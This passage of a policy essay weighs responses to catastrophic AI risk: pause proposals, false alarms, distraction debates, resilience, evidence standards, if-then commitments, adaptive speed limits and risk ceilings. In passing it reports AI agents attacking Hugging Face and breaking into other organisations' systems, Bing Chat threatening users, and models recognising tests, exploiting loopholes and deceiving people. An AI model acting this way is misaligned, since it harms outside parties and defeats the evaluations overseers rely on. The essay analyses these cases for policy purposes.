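It is hard to say whether a six-month pause could have removed even 4.6%. The signatories wanted laboratories to spend the time agreeing on safety rules that outside experts would audit. A few companies might have agreed on some rules in six months, but no legislature was likely to.

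The letter also contained a much more demanding standard, that developers should build powerful systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive". Nobody knows how long it would take to reach that confidence, and a long delay gives up far more of the technology's benefits than a six-month one. Koh and Sanguanmoo quote a much earlier call for restraint from Samuel Butler, whose satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872) contains an argument for destroying the more advanced machines before they become humanity's masters. A country that had followed this advice would have given up most twentieth-century technology.

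### Crying wolf

Robin Hanson told AI Impacts that he was particularly worried about a "crying wolf effect". Enthusiasts have said for fifty years that it is time to colonise space, so people may not believe it when the time really does come. He thinks warnings about AI have the same problem, since some people have been saying for at least seventy years that robots are about to arrive and cause a mess.

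Hanson distinguishes between two kinds of warning. An engineer who says that a pipe in a nuclear plant could break and should be fixed keeps their credibility if the pipe holds, but loses it if they said the pipe would break soon. Experts on AI risk can choose their words carefully, but nobody can control the message of their "fans", and Hanson contrasts 100 experts with 100,000 fans.

There is little direct evidence about false alarms over AI, but there is some about tornado warnings. About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed more people in places with more false alarms. A one-standard-deviation increase in the false-alarm rate raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%. But in a survey of about 4,200 people in the south-eastern United States, published by Lim, Liu and Egnoto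 in 2019, the false-alarm rate in a person's county did not predict whether they took shelter.

An experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015) supports Hanson's distinction between the two engineers. Volunteers received advice on whether to salt a town's roads before cold nights. Slightly reducing the number of false alarms had little effect on whether they followed it. They followed the advice more often and made better decisions when the forecast included the probability of frost.

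These studies suggest that false alarms can do harm, but that stating the odds honestly can limit it. Tornado warnings are a loose comparison, because people soon find out whether a tornado has come, but may not find out for decades whether a warning about AGI was right. Governments still held a summit on AI safety in 2023 after seventy years of early warnings, although nobody knows whether they would have done more had there been fewer.

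Warnings of extinction may also fail to hold people's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who mostly work for advocacy and policy organisations, argue that such warnings have not mobilised the public for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death and underestimate exponential growth. They report that concern rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health.

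### Distraction from present harms

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords similarly warned that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. Price replies that people can care about both, and that good regulation has to deal with both. He accepts that time and money are limited, so the question needs evidence.

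*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested the claim in 2024 with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about existential risks from AI. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

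Headlines about existential risk raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently make people less concerned about immediate harms. In the first experiment, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such harms by 0.18 points. In the second, they lowered ratings of those harms' impact by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but this drop just missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for testing many hypotheses. There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment, where participants in every group thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

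*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* cites the paper as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true", but the experiments don't prove that. They measured what people thought just after reading some headlines, and someone can stay worried about biased software while their government spends its time on something else. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the result as evidence against distraction in individuals that leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Critics such as Nature's editors were worried about these institutional effects.

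Concern about advanced AI most plausibly distracts from other work when both need a fixed resource, such as the hours a parliament has for debating bills. Distraction is less plausible for money, because spending on AI safety has been too small to displace much other work.

Hanson told AI Impacts that very few people are willing to think seriously about the future, and that far too many of them think about AI risk. He would divide their attention among possible futures roughly according to how likely each one is, with some extra for those with extreme consequences.

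### Did early alarm start the race?

Warnings about AI may have increased the danger by encouraging people to build it. In May 2015, Sam Altman told Elon Musk, in an email that later became public in a lawsuit, that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI that December. In 2021, a group who had left OpenAI partly over safety concerns founded Anthropic. Altman wrote in 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned about AI for longer than almost anyone, had helped DeepMind get funding and had played a critical role in the decision to start OpenAI.

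This is good evidence that alarm helped create some of the companies now racing, but it doesn't show that the race would not have happened otherwise. Google had bought DeepMind in 2014, and Google researchers published the design behind today's language models in 2017. Alarm probably added competitors and may have led to powerful systems some years sooner. Much of this harm has already been done, so it is a weaker objection to raising the alarm now.

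Nature's editors similarly claimed that talk of all-powerful machines helps technology companies by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulation. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics* describes the complaint that researchers who study the effects of powerful future systems have to assume those systems are coming, which lends credence to the marketing of people who sell them. Ethicists made a similar complaint about studies of nanotechnology in the 2000s. Investors may indeed hear "dangerously powerful" as "powerful", but it is less clear that such talk weakens the case for regulation, since people who believe in the danger often ask for more regulation. Price objects that Nature's editors questioned scientists' motives without assembling the expertise needed to dismiss their concerns.

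### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor fear that alarm will lead governments to concentrate control of AI in a few hands. This approach, which they call nonproliferation, includes licences for building powerful models and bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that such rules are hard to enforce because the knowledge needed to build AI is already widespread. The rules would also reduce competition, leaving many products dependent on a few models. A flaw in one model would then affect every product that relied on it, much as computer worms once spread through the many machines that ran Microsoft Windows. Outside researchers would also lose the access they need to study the models' safety.

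They prefer resilience, which means preparing society to absorb harm and recover from it. They would improve email filters to stop criminals who use AI to write fraudulent emails, rather than try to build a model that can write only honest ones. They would screen orders for the materials needed for biological attacks. These defences work whether or not an attacker uses AI.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) describes the harm done by past restrictions. The American government restricted exports of encryption software because it might help criminals, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action eventually ended these restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. Kapoor and Narayanan expect restrictions on AI to grow, because models that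 anyone can use are only months behind the best ones. To keep dangerous abilities out of public hands, a government would have to control more and more of what people may build and publish.

Their case for resilience depends partly on their view that AI is a "normal" technology, which people will adopt slowly and keep under control. They consider catastrophic misalignment, in which AI acts against its users' intentions on a vast scale, a speculative risk that may have zero probability. They argue that no one would ever trust important decisions to a system that misread its instructions. In their example, people would immediately shut down and redesign a robot that stole paperclips because someone had told it to fetch them quickly.

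OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before anyone had trusted them with such decisions. OpenAI's response fits the prediction about the robot, but the attack shows that a system can do harm outside a company before it passes the company's tests. Resilience also helps less against a catastrophe from which nobody recovers. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that some of their proposals, such as encouraging open models, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and they say governments should be ready to change policy.

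### Which responses carry which costs?

Price borrows a comparison from the philosopher Heather Douglas. An emergency room accepts many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while a criminal court accepts letting some guilty people go free to avoid convicting innocent ones. Price thinks a possible AI catastrophe should be treated the way an emergency room treats a possible heart attack. That approach is reasonable for tests and research, but restricting companies that have harmed nobody is closer to convicting someone and needs stronger evidence.

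Price suggests about one in 10 million as a crude upper bound on the acceptable risk from species-threatening AI, similar to the risk of a serious accident on an airline flight. If p were that low, the $10 billion programme in the worked case would prevent only $34 million of expected loss. A risk that small could justify paying a few people to monitor it, but not much more.

Watching AI and forecasting its progress doesn't delay anyone's work. The main harm is that people lose credibility if they present their forecasts as certainties. Safety research uses money and talent that could go elsewhere, and it can also speed up AI. Narayanan and Kapoor note that alignment methods, such as training with human feedback, were instrumental in making language models commercially useful. A funder worried about speeding up AI should therefore favor research that reveals dangers over research that mainly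 improves products.

New institutions may leave outdated rules in place, though a regulator that only collects information can do less damage than one that issues licences. Restriction has the largest downsides, because it is the only option that deliberately holds back AI's benefits, and it does the most to concentrate control.

Most of the policies that Narayanan and Kapoor call "no regret" involve monitoring, research or modest institutions. They include research on risks, early warning systems, mandatory incident reporting, whistleblower protections, and more technical experts in government. Narayanan and Kapoor hope that people who disagree about catastrophe can agree on these policies. But in May 2026 they wrote that the US federal government had still taken no concrete action, even on measures that both sides supported, such as transparency and auditing. They warned that policymakers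 who neglect resilience may be forced into more burdensome and less effective restrictions.

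## Can the response be tied to the evidence?

People who disagree about AGI may be able to agree on monitoring and incident reporting, but that doesn't settle when a government should take more costly steps. Several researchers think a government could decide now what evidence would justify each step and act when it appears, without setting a date in advance.

They start from the "evidence dilemma", a term from the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the science for governments. Precautions based on limited evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary. But governments that wait for stronger evidence may be unprepared when the danger comes, and a sudden leap in AI's abilities could make it too late to reduce the risk. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, add that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work. They also note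 that AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly, so a government that always waits for conclusive data will tend to regulate outdated systems.

The 2025 edition mentions two approaches that may ease the dilemma. Some frameworks prescribe precautions when there is new evidence of risk, and others require developers to provide evidence of safety before they release a model. The choice matters most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose a test can't show whether a model would help someone build a weapon. Its developer may release it under the first approach but must wait under the second.

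### How much proof to ask for

In 2024 seventeen researchers, including Rishi Bommasani and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before policymakers adopt "highly committal" policies. This is reasonable if such policies are hard to reverse. The investor Martin Casado wanted policymakers to first understand AI's "marginal risk", the danger it adds beyond that of existing computer systems. This is fair, since restricting a model achieves little if a search engine would help a criminal just as much. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, also appealed to "empirical evidence and science" that year when he vetoed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophes from AI.

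Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, quote all these arguments and reply that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to neglect some risks. They think the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used demands for proof to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer wrote that the science of global warming was too uncertain to justify drastic action. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped run its campaign of delay, later called a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

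These examples show that people can demand evidence in bad faith, but not that everyone who demands it does. The evidence against smoking was strong by 1965. The US Surgeon General had concluded a year earlier that smoking caused lung cancer in men. Nobody has comparable evidence that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe, so a person who asks for it may simply have noticed that it is missing. Casper and colleagues also complain that the 2024 article did not disclose that five of its authors had ties to companies, including one who was a vice president at Meta. Readers should know about those ties, but they don't refute the article's argument.

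A better reason to distrust the existing evidence is that AI companies hold much of it and choose what to publish. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft corrected the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers also advise companies to be careful about putting dangers in writing, because an opponent could use the documents in court. If a government refuses to act without evidence, it gives companies another reason not to produce any.

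### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation, which limits how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet concerns process. Ignorance about an ingredient may be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is also a good reason to require the label. They propose 15 goals for AI policy that would help to produce evidence, including:

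- a government institute that studies risks and evaluates AI systems
- a register of the most advanced systems, including those that companies use only internally
- risk assessments by developers and by independent third parties
- documents describing how a developer would shut its systems down
- prompt reports of serious incidents
- protection and incentives for whistleblowers
- a power for courts to compare a developer's safety documents with those of its peers

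By their assessment, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 goals by February 2025, while China and South Korea had each fully adopted three. Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States had each adopted only one, a government AI institute. Brazil had adopted none, though a bill was pending. No jurisdiction had given courts the power to compare documents. California has since required transparency about companies' safety frameworks and about incidents.

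Casper and colleagues expect developers to object to the burden, and answer that the largest ones have already promised to do much of this work. Others may fear that information gathered under mild rules will lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues reply that evidence is supposed to persuade policymakers, and that stricter rules would follow only if it did.

They are less convincing about thresholds, because a threshold can miss a system. They defend requiring developers to register any system whose training takes more than a set amount of money or computing power, arguing that the worst result would be some unnecessary paperwork. But DeepSeek trained R1 with about a third of the computing power at which the European Union presumes systemic risk, so a register with the same threshold would not have included it.

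Some advocates of evidence-based policy have since moved closer to this position. After his veto, Newsom asked Li and two others to lead a study of AI policy, and Bommasani became one of its main writers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) counts modelling, simulations, adversarial tests and historical comparisons as evidence, as well as harms that have already occurred. It recommends policies that generate more evidence, but also warns that early choices about a technology can shape it for a long time, so waiting has consequences too. To keep thresholds from becoming outdated, it suggests that policymakers plan how to change the numbers and, if necessary, replace the measure.

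A broad definition of evidence lets a government act before anyone has been hurt. But people who distrust forecasts of AGI are likely to distrust simulations of it too, and the definition doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. Skeptics and people who are more worried might find it easier to agree on a threshold before the evidence arrives, while nobody knows which side it will support.

### If-then commitments

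Karnofsky (2024) describes if-then commitments, in which a developer promises to have particular safeguards ready for any model with a particular capability, and to delay deployment if necessary. His earlier Carnegie Endowment paper, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), explains that people on both sides might accept them because they only have to agree on what to do if certain situations arise, not on whether major risks are imminent. Someone who thinks AGI is a century away should find it easy to make a promise about AGI, since they don't expect to have to act on it. MacAskill and Moorhouse add in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that, until the condition is met, such a promise requires only designing and running the tests.

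The seventeen researchers had also asked for a blueprint matching possible conditions, such as a specific capability or harm, with candidate responses. Transformer, a publication about AI, noted that this closely resembled an if-then commitment.

Bengio and colleagues give an example involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If tests find that a model could meaningfully help novices make and use such weapons, its developer will strengthen security, control how people can use the model, and monitor its use in real time.

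To apply this, the developer has to decide what "meaningfully" means. It might give two groups of novices a harmless laboratory task that needs similar skills, let one group use the model, and consider the condition met if that group succeeds at least twice as often. Suppose 3 of 20 people succeed without the model and 6 of 20 with it. The success rate has doubled, but a gap at least this large would occur by chance more than one time in five even if the model made no difference. The developer could run a larger trial, which takes time, or take precautions without being sure that the model helps.

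In 2025 several companies applied stronger safeguards to new models as a precaution, because their tests had set off early warnings or could not rule out that the models had crossed a threshold. This is encouraging, because the companies acted on uncertain evidence. But they could still release the models, so it doesn't show what they would do if their commitments required them to stop.

Governments can attach triggers to their own plans too. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners who expect AGI to be distant should reconsider if AI systems complete software projects lasting several weeks by themselves, or if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. A rough measurement is enough to justify reconsidering a plan, since that takes little effort, but a trigger that stopped an industry would need a much better measurement.

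### How the promises have held up

By 2024 Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed frameworks of this kind, and sixteen companies had said they would write one. Twelve companies published or updated theirs in 2025. The promised responses vary widely. In the versions Bengio and colleagues compared, OpenAI promised to halt development of a model at its "Critical" level until safeguards met a specified standard, and Meta promised to stop development at its own critical level. Microsoft promised further review and mitigations for its highest levels. NVIDIA promised a detailed risk assessment that would need approval from an independent committee, such as its own AI ethics committee.

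*Taking control* (2023) raised an early objection to such policies. A company decides for itself how much risk to accept, nobody forces it to follow its policy, and it can abandon the policy if it believes a competitor is creating an unacceptable risk.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under its new policy, it would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A company that fears losing to a less careful rival has a reason to make this change, as Tan's model of two racing developers showed. But the condition weakens the promise when a race is close, which is when companies are most tempted to take risks.

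Anthropic nevertheless paused some of its riskier training that summer, after its models broke into other organisations' systems. A company can therefore pause training without having promised to, at least for a few weeks and for part of it. OpenAI also paused some training after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

OpenAI's handling of its model Astra came closer to an if-then commitment. The company paused some work on Astra when it could not rule out that the model had reached OpenAI's Critical level for cyber risk. *Path to Astra* later confirmed that it had, and OpenAI began a restricted release two days after that. Perhaps this is how the commitment was supposed to work. But OpenAI itself judged whether Astra had reached the Critical level, which safeguards would be enough, and when they were in place, so it is hard for outsiders to know how strictly the company kept its commitment.

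Outsiders have the same difficulty with other companies. Bengio and colleagues found few external assessments of whether developers follow their frameworks, partly because the companies publish little and nobody has set a standard for such assessments. They cite a study of earlier voluntary commitments that found companies had fulfilled some much better than others.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a forum post, suggests judging the record another way, by imagining the commitments people might have written in 2020. A cautious person might have demanded a pause once AI seemed to deceive people or pretended to share their goals. The post argues that models have now done such things, or nearly done them, and that companies should therefore pause.

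People may have become used to behaviour that would once have alarmed them. But it is easy to choose triggers after learning what happened, and these may have been too sensitive, since the behaviour has not led to a catastrophe. A pause after a weak model's first deceptive answer might have achieved little, because researchers would have had only that model to study. Still, the lack of a catastrophe so far doesn't show that the triggers were wrong, because a good early warning comes before the harm.

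### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

An if-then commitment may have no effect until a model crosses a threshold, and then have a very large effect. Koh and Sanguanmoo study a smoother policy, which caps the scale of a technology and raises the cap faster or slower as evidence arrives.

A company can learn about its technology by scaling it up or by waiting. Scaling up may spread a dangerous technology that nobody can withdraw, while waiting delays the benefits of a safe one.

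The regulator in the model knows that the company may bear less of the harm than society does, or receive more of the gains, but it doesn't know what the company has learned or exactly how the company's interests differ from society's. Suppose an expansion is worth $1 billion to both society and the company if the technology is safe. If the technology is harmful, the expansion costs society $3 billion, of which the company bears $1 billion. If neither expects to learn more, society gains from expansion when the chance of harm is below 25%, and the company gains when it is below 50%.

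The regulator uses only its own information to work out how fast it would expand the technology if it were in direct control. It then forbids the company to go faster but doesn't penalize it for going slower. If the company knows no more than the regulator, it expands up to the limit, and society gets the result the regulator planned. If private evidence makes the company stop earlier, it must believe the chance of harm is above 50%, and society is better off stopping too. The company's private knowledge can therefore only improve on the regulator's plan.

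No policy could guarantee more than this, because in the worst case the company knows nothing more than the regulator, and the regulator can't do better than its own best plan. The cap loses some benefits when a company has good news that the regulator can't see.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, among the policies with this guarantee, only the adaptive speed limit would never give the regulator a reason to replace it later. If-then commitments often lack this property. A company may sincerely promise to stop at a certain capability, then prefer to continue once it gets there.

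The guarantee depends on how good the regulator's information is. A regulator that greatly underestimates the danger will set the limit too high, and the company may have no private evidence that would make it slow down. The regulator must also be able to measure scale and stop anyone who exceeds the limit. The number of users might be a good measure for a chatbot, but not for AGI, which could do harm before its developer released it. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them, and how to enforce them.

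Their main model is about learning whether a technology is dangerous. They explain that the same kind of policy works if waiting also gives people time to make the technology safer, but they don't estimate how much safer.

### A ceiling on danger and a deadline for delay

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) examines what can be achieved in that time. A regulator might want to promise that the monthly risk of catastrophe will stay below a ceiling, and that no advance in AI will be delayed by more than a set number of months, so that a rival country can't take the lead. Gan shows that the regulator can keep both promises only if safety research is productive enough.

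In Gan's model, a laboratory divides its computing power among serving customers, improving AI and researching safety. More capable models are more dangerous, but each gain in safety knowledge reduces the danger from every later model by the same proportion. The last and most capable model must therefore satisfy

halvings of danger needed × months per halving ≤ months available.

Gan illustrates this with a scenario based on judgements by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts, though its figures are assumptions rather than estimates. At full speed, AI takes 18 months to progress from fully automating software engineering to surpassing top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. The regulator can accept a delay of 12 months, for a total of 30 months. Without any safety research, the last model would be about 57 times as dangerous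 as the ceiling allows, so researchers need to halve the danger about 5.8 times. If the laboratory used all its computing power for safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, for a total of about 17 months.

That fits within the deadline. But if research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, it takes more than 30 months, and no policy can keep both promises.

The true requirement is stricter, since the laboratory also has to develop AI. Gan proposes that it spend the first 12 months entirely on safety research, then follow the original development schedule a year late. Computing power doubles every six months in the scenario, so by then the laboratory needs only an eighth of its computing power to improve AI at the original pace, compared with half before. The laboratory can keep both promises this way if research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed.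 At that productivity, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, including everything they would have received in the first two years. If productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69 times the assumed level, it is unknown whether any policy would work.

Gan finds that these limits on productivity stay the same if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, 10% or 5% instead of 75%, but this assumes that the regulator lowers the ceiling in proportion. If the ceiling stayed the same and the chance were 5%, the last model would be only about twice as dangerous as allowed. Halving the danger once would be almost enough, and would take about three months of full-time safety research. Whether a given ceiling is practical therefore depends heavily on the probability of catastrophe.

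A monthly ceiling on risk also sounds stricter than it is. The scenario's ceiling is just under 5% a month for the whole industry, and staying at that ceiling for all 30 months would carry a 77% chance of catastrophe. The plan's total risk is much lower because the monthly risk is far below the ceiling most of the time.

Slowing down can even do harm in this model. If safety research achieves nothing, a rule that shifts computing power away from improving AI raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people spend longer with dangerous models that nobody has made safer.

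Gan's results depend on research productivity, much as the earlier calculations depended on e, the fraction of the risk that a programme removes. Nobody has measured either. A government that wants to tie its response to evidence should therefore study both how well safety research works and how capable AI has become.

### Measuring, timing and enforcing a trigger

Gan's ceiling would require assessors to estimate the monthly chance of an event that has never happened, and Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about such estimates apply here too. Capabilities are easier to test, though they are only loosely related to danger. The tests are also becoming less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. Sarma and colleagues recommend combining several imperfect indicators and updating them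 frequently, because an annual assessment could come too late if progress is fast.

A trigger also has to leave enough time for the response. Suppose that AI becomes dangerous when it can complete tasks that take a person a month, or about 160 working hours, and that safeguards take a year to build. If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it will double three times during that year, so the trigger must be an eighth of the dangerous level, or 20 hours. METR's scale became unreliable at about that length in 2026, so a government using it might not have known whether the trigger had been reached.

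Someone has to write the trigger even earlier. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the latest that Bengio and colleagues covered, did not yet define the company's fourth safety level or any above it. Waiting sensibly avoids inventing detailed rules for systems that nobody understands, but if a company leaves the highest levels blank until its models approach them, it will write the rules when it has the most to lose from strict ones.

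The same conflict of interest makes companies bad at enforcing their own promises. A company that stops alone takes all the losses, shares the benefit with everyone else, and may just let a rival go first. A commitment that binds all the leading developers reduces this problem, since each knows that the others will stop too. A national regulator could enforce such a commitment within one country and has less to gain from breaking it, but it may hesitate if it fears another country will continue. Outside inspectors could detect computing power and distinguish training from serving customers, but Gan notes that they would have more trouble telling safety research from work that makes AI more capable.

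Even weaker rules can give companies more reason to keep their promises. If the law requires a company to publish its framework and report incidents, customers and investors can see when it breaks a promise. Taking weaker precautions than its peers may also become expensive if courts can compare them. A company could respond by promising less, so a government would still need to set some minimum.

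Good triggers would make waiting safer, but perhaps not safe enough. The person who put q at about 27% after the summer of 2026 gave a 95% chance of an early sign, a 70% chance that those who must act would believe it, and a 40% chance that their response would then work. If binding commitments raised the last two chances to 95% and 80%, q would be about 72%, and the expected benefit of waiting in the worked case would rise by about $155 billion. Acting now would still be better, because waiting is better in that case only if q is above 97%. Even to raise q to 72%, people would have to design the tests, prepare the safeguards and agree on an enforcer before any trigger was reached.
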